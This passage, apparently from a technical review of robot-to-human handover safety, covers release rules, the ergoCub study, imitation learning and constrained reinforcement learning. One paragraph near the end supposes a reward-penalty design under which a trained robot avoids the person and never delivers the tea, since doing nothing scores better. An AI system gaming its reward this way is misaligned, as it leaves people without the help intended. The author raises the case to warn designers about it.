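A fixed meeting point also forces people to wait. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, recorded 1,000 handovers between people in which the receiver was walking. The receiver went straight to the giver in 900 of them and wandered or paused in the other 100. Their robot finds the recorded walks most similar to the current receiver's and moves its hand along a weighted average of the givers' hand paths in those recordings. In tests on recordings held back from training, its predictions of the giver's hand position were off by about 5.5 cm for direct walks and 6.2 cm for the others.

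Eight people in their twenties and thirties then tried the robot. For comparison, they also tried a fixed handover, in which they walked to a set area and waited for the arm to bring the object to their hand. The fixed handover took 6.9 seconds on average, not counting a two-second pause while the robot confirmed that it had found the hand. The moving one took 3.2 seconds. Participants rated their comfort at 4.3 out of 5 for the moving handover and 3.1 for the fixed one.

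The study is good evidence that young adults prefer not to wait for a robot, but it doesn't show that the moving handover was safer, because Kim and colleagues didn't report contact forces. The contact limits apply to relative speed, so someone who walks into a motionless arm at 1 metre per second exceeds the limit of 0.8 metres per second calculated earlier for the chest. The robot reduces the relative speed if it draws its hand back as the person approaches, and increases it if it reaches out. An older person may also need to let go of a walking frame to take the object, so the robot should wait until she has sat down.

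### Feeling safe and being safe

Most handover studies measure felt safety, meaning how safe people say they feel. Measured safety depends on things like contact force, distance and the number of spills. The two often go together, but a robot can improve one without the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested their two rules on 30 people aged 22 to 35 by switching each one off. Without the rule that kept the gripper clear of the hand, the average rating for perceived safety fell from 6.1 to 4.7 out of 7, while comfort hardly changed. Without the rule that left the useful part free, people rated the robot as less competent. The clearance rule presumably also prevents some trapped fingers, but the researchers reported only the ratings, not how often the gripper touched anyone.

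How dangerous an object seems can differ from how much harm it can do. Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*, let 48 people adjust how fast a robot arm approached and how far away it stopped, until they felt most comfortable. Both settings depended on how dangerous the object seemed. In an earlier survey, people had rated objects' danger from 0 to 100, giving a chef's knife 70.8, a plate 36.7 and a coffee cup 34.7. The cup scored slightly lower than the plate, although a hot drink can do far more harm. Respondents may have been picturing an empty cup.

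The slowest speed offered was 44 cm per second. In the earlier example, the stricter limits that Fraunhofer proposed would allow only about 30 cm per second where the robot might hit a person's chest. A home robot could sensibly move more slowly than its safety limit to suit people's preferences, but never faster.

Moving the arm faster gains very little when a robot hands a mug of tea to someone in an armchair. Going from 0.3 to 0.6 metres per second quadruples the arm's kinetic energy. It also increases the stopping distance from about 2 cm to 7 cm if the robot brakes gently enough to keep the tea in the mug. Filling the mug less helps more than moving faster, because with the tea 3 cm below the rim instead of 1 cm, the robot can brake three times as hard, at a steady rate, without spilling.

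Approaching very slowly also causes problems. In an assembly experiment that Oechsner and colleagues describe, people preferred a robot that approached at 34 cm per second to one that approached at 18 or 51. Someone who has held out an arm for several seconds may lean forward and grab the object, which is dangerous if she is sitting on the edge of her chair.

### Showing what the robot is about to do

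People are less likely to grab or flinch if they know what is coming. A robot with a head can signal this most easily by looking at the person. According to *On-The-Go Robot-to-Human Handovers with a Mobile Manipulator* (2022), an earlier user study found that people reached for an object sooner when the robot kept looking at their face. The robot in the 2022 paper looks at the person's face as it approaches, then looks away when the handover is over. It also drives with its arm tucked in and extends it only to offer something, so carrying and offering look different.

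Other work on gaze covers handovers from person to robot. Faibish (2022), in *Human-Robot Handovers*, showed 72 people videos of a robot and ran a separate in-person study. People in both preferred a robot that looked at the giver's face, then the hand, then the face again. Faibish found no evidence that this depended on the object's size or fragility, or on whether the giver was sitting. These results cover what people like and how well they can judge the timing. A gaze that makes someone reach sooner could even cause trouble if the robot is handing over hot tea and isn't ready.

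The robot also has to decide when to react to a reaching hand. In *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, Leusmann, Felder and colleagues asked 20 people to hand a bottle to a robot. They tested five start times for the robot's movement, on average between 2.4 and 6.0 seconds after a signal to begin, and people preferred about 3.4 seconds. A long chime signalled that the robot was approaching, and a short one that its gripper was closing. Without the sounds, people were unsure when the gripper would close.

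A robot that reacts early has to guess from less of the movement. The network that recognised handovers was right about 93% of the time on test recordings, which at 30 frames per second means roughly two errors a second. A robot should therefore move only after the network has classified several frames the same way. Even then, a woman reaching for her glasses may look much as she does when reaching for her tea, and Leusmann and colleagues say that researchers lack recordings of such similar movements. A robot holding a hot drink could reduce the risk by saying "I'm bringing your tea closer" and starting slowly, which gives her time to object.

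*Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021) explores displaying the robot's plan in the person's view of the room. The display could show exactly where the object will arrive, but speech needs no extra equipment and works better for someone with poor eyesight. The robot also has to keep signalling after contact. About three quarters of the people who tried GENESIS-Handover said they weren't sure when the robot would let go.

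### Setting the object down, asking or refusing

Placing an object on a table is often better than handing it over. Choi and colleagues had a robot deliver a phone, a medicine bottle and a TV remote to eight people with motor impairments, mostly due to ALS, a disease that gradually takes away the ability to move. The robot succeeded in 97% of deliveries to a table and 78% to the hand. Four participants preferred the table and four the hand, even though the table was more reliable. *Hand Over or Place On The Table?* (2025) found that 15 people busy with a typing game had a better experience when the robot used the table.

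Setting an object on a table helps only someone who can reach the table and lift the object. Choi and colleagues suggest that, for people with severe impairments, the robot could keep holding the object while the person uses it. For example, a robot might steady a pill bottle while someone with a weak grip opens it.

Asking the person is worthwhile when a mistake would be serious. Zhang and colleagues' system identified the right object and grip from a spoken request in 88% of trials, and most of the errors occurred when several objects fitted the request. Bringing the wrong cup might mean a second trip, but confusing two similar pill bottles could give someone the wrong medicine. For pill bottles, the robot should therefore read the label aloud and wait for confirmation.

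No experiment has compared all these options for the three objects, so the defaults below are a judgement based on the hazards and studies described so far.

| Object | Hand it over if | Set it down if | Ask, wait or refuse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | A steady adult is ready and has no suitable surface nearby | There is a clear surface, with the handle towards the person | A child is close by or the person seems confused |
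| Full mug of tea | She can't lift it from a table but can hold it securely | A stable table is within her reach and out of a toddler's | She is asleep or lying down, or has a child on her lap |
| Pill bottle | She can't pick it up but can hold it in her palm | She can reach it and lift it herself | More than one bottle fits the request, or she may already have taken the dose |

Refusing can also be dangerous. If the robot won't bring the tea, the woman may get up to fetch it and fall. When the robot refuses, it should therefore offer an alternative, such as a cup with a lid, a cooler drink or a call to a carer.

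## Deciding when to let go

When a robot hands someone a mug of hot tea, it has to judge when to let go after the person's fingers close on the mug. If it lets go before they have a firm grip, the mug falls. Letting go too late can also spill the tea, because the person is already pulling and the mug jerks towards them when it comes free.

Suppose she is pulling with 10 newtons when the robot suddenly lets go of a 0.5 kg mug. Using the earlier effective mass of 0.6 kg for her hand, the mug and hand accelerate at 10 / 1.1, or about 9 m/s², until she relaxes her arm. In the earlier example, the tea reached the rim at a steady acceleration of 2.5 m/s². A short jerk tilts the surface less than steady acceleration does, but 9 m/s² is so far above that figure that the tea could still spill. If she were pulling with only 1 newton, the acceleration would be about 0.9 m/s².

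### How people time it

In *Grip forces and load forces in handovers*, Chan, Parker and colleagues (2012) had 18 people pass weighted objects to each other in pairs while sensors recorded both people's grip and load forces. The receiver tightened their grip as they took on the load, mirroring the way the giver loosened theirs. The giver also kept squeezing for a moment after their own load had dropped to about zero. This takes the receiver a little extra effort but protects the object if their grasp is poor.

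*A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers*, by Medina, Duvallet and colleagues, reports the same pattern in the giver's grip in a smaller set of 25 handovers. The giver's hand also sank slightly while the receiver's rose, so the arms helped transfer the weight. Earlier studies it cites put the whole transfer at 300 to 500 milliseconds.

People manage this speed partly by watching. Controzzi, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object*, measured 14 givers with and without a blindfold. Givers who could see began to loosen their grip about 5 milliseconds after the receiver touched the object, compared with about 108 milliseconds when blindfolded. Five milliseconds is too soon to be a reaction to the touch, so they must have predicted the contact from the approaching hand. Givers who could see also let go faster when the receiver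 reached faster.

### How much grip the object needs

Two fingers that each press with force G can hold a load of up to 2μG, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the fingers and the object. To carry a mass m, each finger therefore has to press with at least:

G_min = m g / 2μ

To hold a 0.5 kg mug with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger of a two-fingered gripper must press with at least 4.9 newtons. Once the person taking it carries half the weight, the minimum falls to about 2.5 newtons.

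A person's pull adds to the load on the robot's grip. If she pulls a mug sideways along the robot's fingertips with 3 newtons while the robot still carries half the mug's weight, or 2.45 newtons, the combined load is √(2.45² + 3²), or 3.9 newtons, and each finger has to press that hard. If the robot had already loosened its grip to 2.5 newtons, the mug would slip from its hand while it was still carrying half the weight. A mug held off-centre can also twist between the fingers, which is why *Handover Control for Human-Robot and Robot-Robot Collaboration* sets the grip force from both the straight and the twisting load.

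A robot can imitate a human giver with a rule of this form:

G = k α m g / 2μ + G₀

Here α is the share of the weight that the robot still carries, k is a safety margin and G₀ is the small grip force that remains when the load reaches zero. With k = 1.3 and G₀ = 1 newton, the robot squeezes with 7.4 newtons at the start, 4.2 when the woman supports half the weight and 1 when she supports all of it. She can then slide the mug free by pulling with 1 newton.

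The weak point of the formula is μ, the coefficient of friction. If the mug is wet and μ is 0.25, each finger must press with 9.8 newtons to hold it, so the robot in this example would drop the mug before the woman touched it.

### Fixed force thresholds

Many robots use a simpler rule and open the hand once the force on the object passes a set value. This value is hard to choose. Hendrich, Liebrecht and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 20 newtons in *Optimal Interaction Forces for Natural Robot-Human Handover*. Everyone disliked having to pull with more than 10 newtons. People rated thresholds of 1 newton or less best, but accepted higher ones for heavier objects.

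A threshold that low makes drops likely. Li and colleagues tested a 1-newton rule in 120 handovers with 12 blindfolded people and 30 kinds of object. The person had a firm hold at release in only 67.5% of the handovers. The robot often opened its hand almost as soon as the object touched the person's hand. The blindfolds kept people from compensating for the robot's mistakes, so people who could see would probably have caught more objects.

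The arm's own movement can also trigger the release rule. A 0.5 kg mug accelerating at 2 m/s² exerts a force of 1 newton on the hand carrying it, and a sensor in the wrist also registers the force from accelerating the robot's hand. In *Enhancing Object Release Fluency in Robot to Human Handover*, Penzotti and Controzzi (2025) had the robot move the object around after picking it up to work out how its mass was distributed. The program then subtracted the forces caused by the arm's motion.

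In one experiment, fifteen healthy adults took a light object from a robot while its arm was still moving, and no handover failed. The robot typically detected a person's grasp about 30 milliseconds after it was secure, so it can react quickly without anticipating the grasp as a human giver would. But everyone was trying to take the object, so the experiment couldn't measure how often an accidental touch would open the robot's hand.

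The same limitation applies to evidence that people like a quick release. In a second experiment by Controzzi and colleagues, 11 men took a 160-gram object from a robotic hand that began to open at either 0.34 or 0.8 newtons. They generally preferred the more sensitive setting and a faster opening, and hardly any of them found even the fastest release too early. But these were young men rating fluency as they reached for a light, harmless object, so their ratings are a poor guide to how sensitive a hand should be when it holds hot tea.

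Some robots also have a time limit. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), the robot let go after a pull of 3 newtons, or after 10 seconds if nobody had pulled hard enough. The limit keeps the robot from holding on indefinitely, but if the woman has dozed off, the tea spills on her. It would be safer for the robot to put the mug down when time runs out.

### Following the load

Under a load rule, the robot loosens its grip as its share of the weight falls. In *A human-inspired controller for robot-human object handovers*, Chan (2012) built such a controller for a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, and found it more efficient and intuitive than existing ones. Controzzi and colleagues report that the same group later found that people did not feel safe when the robot finished letting go at the exact moment they took the full weight. This supports having the robot keep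 some extra grip, as human givers do.

Li and colleagues tested a cruder version because their gripper could not adjust its force in real time. It opened once the person carried 80% of the weight, or half a newton for very light objects. The success rate was 65%. A slight upward push on a toothbrush or a pill box was enough to make the gripper open too soon. With heavier objects, some people took a firm hold but didn't lift, so the robot never let go and they eventually gave up.

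A robot that lets go when it stops sensing an object's weight can't identify what is carrying that weight. If it lowers a mug onto the edge of an armrest, the load disappears and the robot's hand opens, whether or not the receiver is holding the mug. Waiting for the load to shift also makes the robot slower than a person. In *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023), the receiver's grip became stronger than the giver's before the load had noticeably shifted.

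### Testing the direction of the pull

A robot can ignore many accidental touches by letting go only when it feels a force in the direction it expects the person to take the object. A bump from the side or a hand leaning on a mug has no effect. But a brief tug in the right direction still opens the robot's hand, as does a sleeve catching on the handle. If the person draws the mug down towards their lap instead of straight towards them, the robot may hold on although they have it securely. Using an upward pull as the signal is no better, because a touch from below can produce the same force.

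Li and colleagues made the robot test the person's grasp before letting go. When the robot detects contact, it moves the object up and down by at most 2 cm and measures the resistance. A hand that merely touches the object from below resists only the downward movement, while a hand that grips it resists both. The program takes the last second of data and fits one line to the forces during upward movement and another to those during downward movement. The robot lets go only if the program calculates with 99% confidence that the person could carry half the object's weight and resist with half a newton in both directions.

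This worked in 117 of 120 handovers (97.5%). Some people found it overcautious and rated the 1-newton rule slightly easier to use, even though the robot dropped far more objects under that rule. A strong sideways push can still make the test give the wrong result, because friction then resists movement both up and down. The experiment didn't measure spills, and moving a full mug up and down against someone's fingers could cause one. A robot carrying tea might have to probe with much smaller movements, which would be harder to distinguish from sensor noise.

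### Learning the release from people

Engineers can train a network on recorded handovers instead of choosing a rule. Khanna, Björkman and Smith trained one on the forces just before human givers let go of a 0.8 kg baton. They report in *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023) that 95% of participants ranked the network-controlled release as the most natural of those they tried with this baton.

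But with much lighter or heavier objects, the learned release was neither the fastest nor the most natural, according to Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2025) in *Impact of Object Weight in Handovers*. They have since recorded 3,235 more handovers with five other weights and developed a release that adapts to weight. A robot that carries tea would meet this problem every day, because a full mug may weigh twice as much as an empty one.

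The table compares the rules. Some of the entries follow from how the rule works and not from an experiment.

| Release rule | Drops the object when | Holds on too long when |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed force threshold | Someone bumps the object, or the arm accelerates | The threshold is high and the person pulls gently |
| Grip follows load | An armrest or a knuckle carries the weight | The person grips a heavy object without lifting it |
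| Pull direction | A short tug or a caught sleeve pulls the expected way | The person pulls in an unexpected direction |
| Probing up and down | A strong sideways push resembles a grip | The person's hold is too loose to resist clearly |
| Learned release | An accidental contact resembles a pull in the training data | The object or the person differs from the training data |

### The ergoCub study

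In September 2026, Marra, Berti and colleagues published the most detailed test of a large model that learns when to let go, *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*. They trained a humanoid called ergoCub to hold a box in both hands and give it to someone. The team started from GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA with about 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on their own demonstrations.

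Eight people each took the box from the robot 50 times while an operator controlled the robot with a virtual-reality headset. Half of these demonstrations used compliance. Most included misleading behaviour before the real handover. People moved their hands close to the box without touching it, pushed it the wrong way, or touched it on and off. They said aloud when they began to pull in earnest, and the operator made the robot let go about a second later. The delay gave the sensors time to register the pull, but it also trained the model to wait before releasing the box.

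The model receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and the forces on eight fingertips, four on each hand. It runs at 10 steps a second. It plans 16 steps at a time and carries out 8 before planning again, so a new touch can take up to 0.8 seconds to affect the plan.

Fingertip sensors take readings much faster than the model runs, so Marra and colleagues trained a separate network to compress the last 0.9 seconds of touch from 1,536 numbers to 24. Describing the current forces alone also takes 24 numbers, so the team could compare a policy that had a touch history with one that had only the current reading, without changing anything else.

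Both policies were tested on ten difficult recordings that were not in their training data, with shakes, taps and pushes in the wrong direction. The policy with only current forces crossed the release threshold 51 times, and the one with touch history crossed it 3 times. These totals include both correct and mistaken crossings. The policy without history also made four clearer errors, in which it planned to open the hands for more than 1.5 seconds when it should have held on. The policy with history made no errors of this kind. Because these were recordings, neither policy could drop anything or influence what the person did next.

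### The trial with ten people

Marra and colleagues then tested three versions on the real robot. The full system had touch history and a fast controller that made the hands compliant, so they gave way when someone pulled. One reduced version kept the compliance but had no touch data, and the other kept the touch history but held its arms stiffly.

Ten new people did ten trials with each version, 300 in all. In half of the trials, the robot was supposed to let go when the person pulled. The pull was ordinary, weak or slow, or came after the robot had bent forward to follow the person stepping back. In the other half, the robot was supposed to keep holding for 30 seconds while the person tried to mislead it. The person tapped the box, pushed it steadily in the wrong direction, gave it short tugs, or gripped it without pulling, sometimes after the robot had bent forward. Each of these trials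 ended with a real pull so that the person could take the box.

| Measure | Full system | Compliance, no touch | Touch, no compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct release or hold | 93% | 54% | 82% |
| Released within 2.8 s of a real pull | 92% | 45% | 80% |
| Median delay before release | 1.70 s | 2.35 s | 2.00 s |
| Peak pull before release | 4.07 N | 4.67 N | 4.74 N |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
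| People who rated it safest | 10 of 10 | None | None |

In one trial with the full system, a participant gave the box two short tugs that peaked at 3.8 newtons, and the robot held on. It let go when the participant pulled with the same peak force for about 1.5 seconds. A robot with a 3-newton threshold would have opened its hands at the first tug. So the full system had learned to respond to how long a pull lasts as well as how strong it is.

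The full system succeeded in 93% of trials, but the imbalance in its failures matters for safety. It failed in only one of the 50 trials where it should have let go, but let go in six of the 50 where it should have held on, including four of the ten trials with short tugs. Marra and colleagues attribute two of the six to participants pulling for too long or in the direction of a real handover. That is a fair defence of the software, but people at home will also pull in these ways by accident.

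The robot falsely released the object in 12% of the hold trials, but participants were deliberately trying to mislead it, so this is not an everyday rate. Fifty trials are also too few to show that dangerous mistakes are rare. Most of the remaining mistakes were the kind that would spill tea on someone.

All ten participants still rated this version the safest. But when asked whether the robot had avoided unexpected releases, they gave it 5.0 out of 7, the same as the stiff version with touch. Its smoothness probably influenced their overall sense of safety.

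### Why cameras and compliance can mislead the policy

Without touch data, the robot did worst when someone gripped a box but didn't pull. It correctly held on in only 10% of those trials. Hands resting on a box look much like hands about to take it, and the fingers often hide the contact from the camera. Even a perfect view of someone's fingers around a mug handle wouldn't show how much weight they are carrying.

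Human givers time their release by sight, but they can still use touch to correct a wrong prediction. *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* reports that blindfolding givers delayed their release, while dulling their touch with a glove didn't. A glove doesn't remove touch completely, though, so givers may still rely on it to notice that something has gone wrong.

Compliance can also cause a policy without touch data to let go at the wrong time. In the demonstrations with compliance, the person pulled, the robot's hands moved towards them, and the operator then opened the hands. The policy can easily learn from this to open the hands whenever they move towards a person. But they also move that way when someone leans on the box or the robot bends forward. With touch data, the policy can detect whether someone is actually pulling.

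The stiff version avoided this confusion, but people sometimes pulled the box out before the hands had finished opening, and it fell in 4% of trials. Neither of the other versions dropped it. Compliance therefore made the physical transfer safer, even though the robot had more difficulty deciding when to let go.

The study doesn't show exactly how much of the trouble came from relying on vision, because the version without touch also had compliance. A fourth version with neither touch nor compliance would have separated the two effects.

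### From a box to a mug of tea

Marra and colleagues used one type of box and list other objects and grips as future work. A box held in two hands has no hot sides, blade or open rim, and dropping it seldom hurts anyone. A mug held in one hand tilts more easily, and the robot may already be gripping the only part that is safe to hold.

The study also reports no tests with people who have a tremor, a weak grip or dementia. A tremor produces several short pulls a second, which could look like the disturbances the policy learned to ignore. The full system released the box every time someone used a weak or slow pull, which is encouraging, but a volunteer pretending to be weak can still hold the box steadily. Someone who is really weak may be able to support the mug but not pull it for a second and a half. The robot would then hold on, as it learned to do when people grip without pulling.

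The median delay of 1.7 seconds is several times longer than a transfer between two people, and the woman has to keep her arm out the whole time. This is probably acceptable for hot tea if it means fewer false releases. It may not be acceptable for a walking stick handed to someone who is standing unsteadily, because a late release could pull them over.

Adding a conventional check that can block a learned release can make it safer. The robot would open its hand only if the policy signaled a release and the wrist sensor had shown for half a second that the woman was carrying most of the weight. The check can only prevent releases, so it can't cause a false one, but it will sometimes delay a correct one. If the policy and the check still give different results after several seconds, the robot can ask her to let go, then put the mug on the side table itself.

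## Training the policy

The policy has to learn to recognize which object a person wants and when they are ready to take it, because safety checks and filters only block dangerous commands. It can learn this from examples, from trial and error, or from both. Developers usually begin with examples, an approach called imitation learning, because a robot that learned only by trial and error would hit many people during training.

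### What to record, and whom

A policy can react only to signals in its training data, and video misses much of what happens while giver and receiver are both holding the object. In *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers*, Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2023) recorded motion and forces together in 8,672 handovers between 26 people. Demonstrations on a robot should include motion and forces too, along with the gripper's opening and the torque in each joint. Forces also change too quickly for a camera to track well. The ergoCub team recorded about 70 fingertip readings a second but only 10 images, so a tug lasting 0.2 seconds appears in two images and about 14 force readings.

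A home robot's training data should come from the kind of people who will use it, including some with a tremor, a weak grip or poor eyesight, sitting in chairs like their own. Li and colleagues point out that learned release rules pick up assumptions from their training data, for example that anyone who wants the object will deliberately pull it upwards. Developers can use mugs of cold water, which weigh the same as mugs of tea, so that nobody risks a scald. They should also leave some people out of the training data and test the policy on them later.

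Recording only successful handovers will produce misleading data. Suppose that in 95 of 100 recordings, the robot lets go soon after a hand closes around the mug. A policy that always lets go would match those 95 but miss the five that could help it prevent a spill. People sometimes do something unexpected during a handover. *Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (2020) tested a robot that took objects from people. An observer stopped 5.7% of the trials, most often because the person moved the object after the handover had started.

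The table suggests some recordings for the armchair example.

| What the person does | What the operator makes the robot do | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches out, then draws back | Stop and keep the mug level | Chasing a retreating hand |
| Tugs the mug briefly | Hold on | False release |
| Shakes her head or says "not now" | Back away and put the mug on the side table | Treating every approach as the start of a release |
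| Takes the mug but starts to lose her hold | Tighten the grip again | Completing a release that has gone wrong |
| Knocks the arm off course | Return slowly to a safe position | Moving unpredictably from an unfamiliar position |

Every ergoCub demonstration ended with a release, so none showed the robot what to do if the person no longer wanted the box.

Few public datasets of failures exist, so *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) collected its own. Six people each passed a cup to a robot and got it back 12 times, and the team recorded 17 failures. The survey of contact-rich tasks by Zhang and colleagues lists the shortage of detailed data on failures and near misses as one reason why safety research on VLAs lags.

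### How small errors grow

Even with good demonstrations, a copied policy makes small errors. If it moves the arm 1 mm too far, the next camera image differs slightly from those in the training data, so the next movement may be a little worse. A simple model of this is:

e(t+1) = C × e(t) + ε

Here e is the arm's distance from the path the operator would have taken, ε is the error added at each step, and C is the factor by which the old error shrinks or grows. Suppose ε is 1 mm and the policy takes 50 steps, or five seconds at ten steps a second. If C is 0.9, the error levels off at about 1 cm. If C is 1, it reaches 5 cm, and if C is 1.1, it reaches 1.2 metres.

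A stable arm, which settles down after a disturbance, doesn't necessarily keep C below 1. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a copied policy can make errors grow exponentially even on a stable system. Their proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations. The corrections that steady one system destabilize the other, so any policy the learner copies will be wrong for one of them. In a simulation of such a case, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. The proof covers the worst case for fairly simple policies, and a real arm may behave much better.

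*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two common practices help. The first is action chunking, which the ergoCub policy also used, where the robot carries out several planned movements before it takes a new observation. This gives it fewer chances to react badly to its own small errors. Chunking works if the system is stable without the policy, which an ordinary position controller beneath the policy usually ensures. The second practice is to add random noise to the operator's commands during recording, so that the data contain small deviations and the operator's corrections.

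Neither practice is enough for handovers. Jolting a robot arm that is holding a full mug near someone is dangerous, so an operator would have to record the noisy demonstrations with an empty cup or well away from people. Noise also varies only the robot's movements. The analysis assumes that the robot's actions alone determine what happens next, but in a handover the person may hesitate or pull away. The robot can learn how to respond only from recordings of people doing these things.

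### Reinforcement learning with a limit on harm

Reinforcement learning can discover movements that nobody demonstrated, such as a gentler approach than an operator can manage with a joystick. To limit harm during the task, researchers usually add a constraint. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the traditional form, which is to find the policy that will:

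maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(t)] subject to E[C] ≤ b

The reward at step t is r(t), and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. C is the total cost of one attempt, for example the number of newtons by which contact force exceeded a limit, and b is the budget for that cost. E means the average over many attempts.

Because the constraint applies to the average, it still permits rare hard contacts. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the example of a policy that causes no harm in 95% of runs and harm of size L in the rest. The policy stays within the budget b as long as 0.05 × L ≤ b. With a budget of 5 newtons, a robot could therefore exceed the force limit by 100 newtons in one handover out of 20. Someone who receives three objects a day would experience this about once a week.

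A stricter constraint limits the average cost of the worst runs, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk. In this example, the worst 5% of runs have an average cost of 100 newtons, far over the budget of 5. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports that policies from standard algorithms can have large violations in their worst runs. On the two tasks with the most severe violations, training with a lower average budget than the task required was enough to control the worst runs, and the policies still earned a reasonable reward. On the navigation tasks, however, safe runs either achieved little or were too rare to bring the worst tenth under control. A constraint on the worst runs therefore helps only if the robot can find a way to be both safe and useful, such as, probably, approaching slowly when it hands over a mug of tea.

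Even this constraint limits an average, so it can miss very rare events. If a robot hits someone with a force 500 newtons over the limit once in 10,000 handovers, that blow adds only 1 newton to the average of the worst 5%. The training runs may also never include such a blow.

Many developers subtract a penalty for contact force from the reward instead of using the constraint. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and each newton of contact force loses 3. People pulled the box from ergoCub with a peak force of about 4 newtons, so an ordinary handover would score −2 (10 − 12). A robot that stays on the far side of the room scores 0, so training teaches it to avoid the woman instead of delivering her tea. If the penalty is only 0.1 points per newton, a delivery with a 60-newton shove still scores 4. Penalizing only force above a safe level would be better. Developers should also track how often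 the robot delivers, because a robot that never goes near anyone records no contact force.

### ContactRL

The December 2025 study *ContactRL* treats gentle contact as part of the goal. Its robot picks up small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm, where it can hardly avoid touching the hand. Researchers at the University of Glasgow trained the policy in simulation, with a flat 0.5 kg plate in place of the hand. The policy receives the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, then outputs the next small movement.

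The robot loses points for its distance from the hand until it reaches the object, which earns it 500 points. On contact, it also earns points for keeping the force F low. The researchers give separate formulas for forces up to and above 50 newtons, their threshold for discomfort, but both simplify to 50 − F. Two more terms discourage abrupt changes in movement and encourage long steps far from the hand and short ones near it.

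In the final version, the force term counts double. The contact bonus and the force term together give 598 points for a 1-newton touch and 480 for a 60-newton blow, and the total falls below zero only above 300 newtons. The robot is therefore unlikely to learn to avoid the hand, but the reward doesn't set a firm limit at 50 newtons.

The researchers compared five versions of the reward over 1,000 simulated attempts. When they rewarded only reaching, the force exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of attempts. Adding the force penalty reduced this to 13% without slowing the robot, but doubling the penalty's weight made the robot overcautious. When they kept the doubled weight and added both movement terms, which guided how the robot approached, the rate fell to 0.2% and the robot completed the task quickly.

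They also compared ContactRL with two standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed to keep the average cost within its budget at each update, while SAC-Lagrangian adjusts the size of the penalty during training.

| Method | Success | Force above 50 N | Average force | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 0.2% | 9.9 N | 0.50 s |
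| CPO | 33.3% | 2.4% | 6.1 N | 0.35 s |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 0.2% | 14.8 N | 1.08 s |

CPO had the lowest average force but exceeded 50 newtons 12 times as often as the others, so a low average force doesn't mean a policy is safe. The comparison may favor ContactRL, because the researchers chose its reward weights by testing them on this task and report no similar search for the other methods.

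For the real robot, they added a filter that limits kinetic energy to 0.3 joules. They used a mass of 0.93 kg, so the filter caps the speed at about 0.8 metres per second. They argue that this keeps the force below 50 newtons, but the spring model from the section on limits gives about 130 newtons for a free hand at that speed. To stay below 50 newtons, the cap would need to be about 0.3 metres per second. A palm may be softer than the model assumes, but the forces in the physical test were probably low more because the policy slowed down near the hand than because of the filter.

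In that test, the robot took five kinds of object from the palms of 12 healthy people. Each object lay in two poses, with three attempts at each, for a total of 360 trials. The peak force stayed below 10 newtons in all trials, below 7 in 95% of them and below 3 in most. Cylinders and screws led to higher forces than cubes.

The participants may have helped to keep the forces low. The researchers had told them to be careful, and some made small adjustments by hand so that the robot could complete the pickup. The gripper ended up within 1 cm of its target in only half of 30 separate reaching tests, and its average vertical error was 4.2 cm. The researchers attribute these errors partly to the filter, which suppressed small corrections near the target. They report no success rate for the 360 trials.

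The approach and the first touch carry over best to giving. A robot offering a mug also has to slow down near a hand, and a reward for gentle contact would suit that task too. But ContactRL's simulated object weighs 2 grams, and the robot ends the task by closing its gripper. It never has to transfer a load, decide when to let go or keep a drink level. To train a robot to give, researchers would have to reward it for keeping the mug upright and for letting go only once the person is carrying the weight. The simulated hand would also have to grip and pull the mug, and sometimes withdraw without taking it.

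### Simulated people and reconstructed scenes

Robots can practise with simulated people without hurting anyone, but it is difficult to make simulated people realistic. In *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds* (2023), Christen, Yang and colleagues replayed recorded movements of people holding out objects. They trained a robot first with the hand held still, then with the hand and robot moving at the same time. About 9% of the simulated test handovers still failed because the robot touched the hand.

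A recorded hand motion replayed in training follows the same path whatever the robot does. The hand never flinches from a fast arm or waits for a slow one, so the robot can't learn how its own movements affect people. This limitation is more serious when the robot is giving an object, because the person has to come and take it.

Simulated images also tend to look different from real ones, so a policy that works on a computer may fail in a living room. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning human-to-robot handovers through 3D scene reconstruction*, avoid this by building their training scenes from photographs. Their robot learns to take objects from people without any data from a real robot. The method has four steps:

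1. A program turns a few colour and depth images of a person holding an object into a 3D scene, using Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs.
2. A neural network proposes grips on the object, and the program discards any that come within 10 cm of the hand.
3. The program plots 15 paths to each chosen grip and renders what a camera on the robot's wrist would see along the way.
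4. A policy trains on these images to predict the next movement and to recognise when it is 30 cm from the grip, ready for the final approach.

Wu and colleagues trained the policy on 16 household objects, then tested it on a real robot arm with four people who stood still. The safety rate in the table is the share of successful grasps that did not harm the hand.

| Object | Successful grasps | Safety rate |
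|---|---|---|
| Mustard bottle | 93% | 100% |
| Potted meat can | 85% | 100% |
| Screwdriver | 70% | 100% |
| Blackboard eraser | 65% | 84% |
| Tomato soup can | 55% | 100% |
| Scissors | 35% | 100% |

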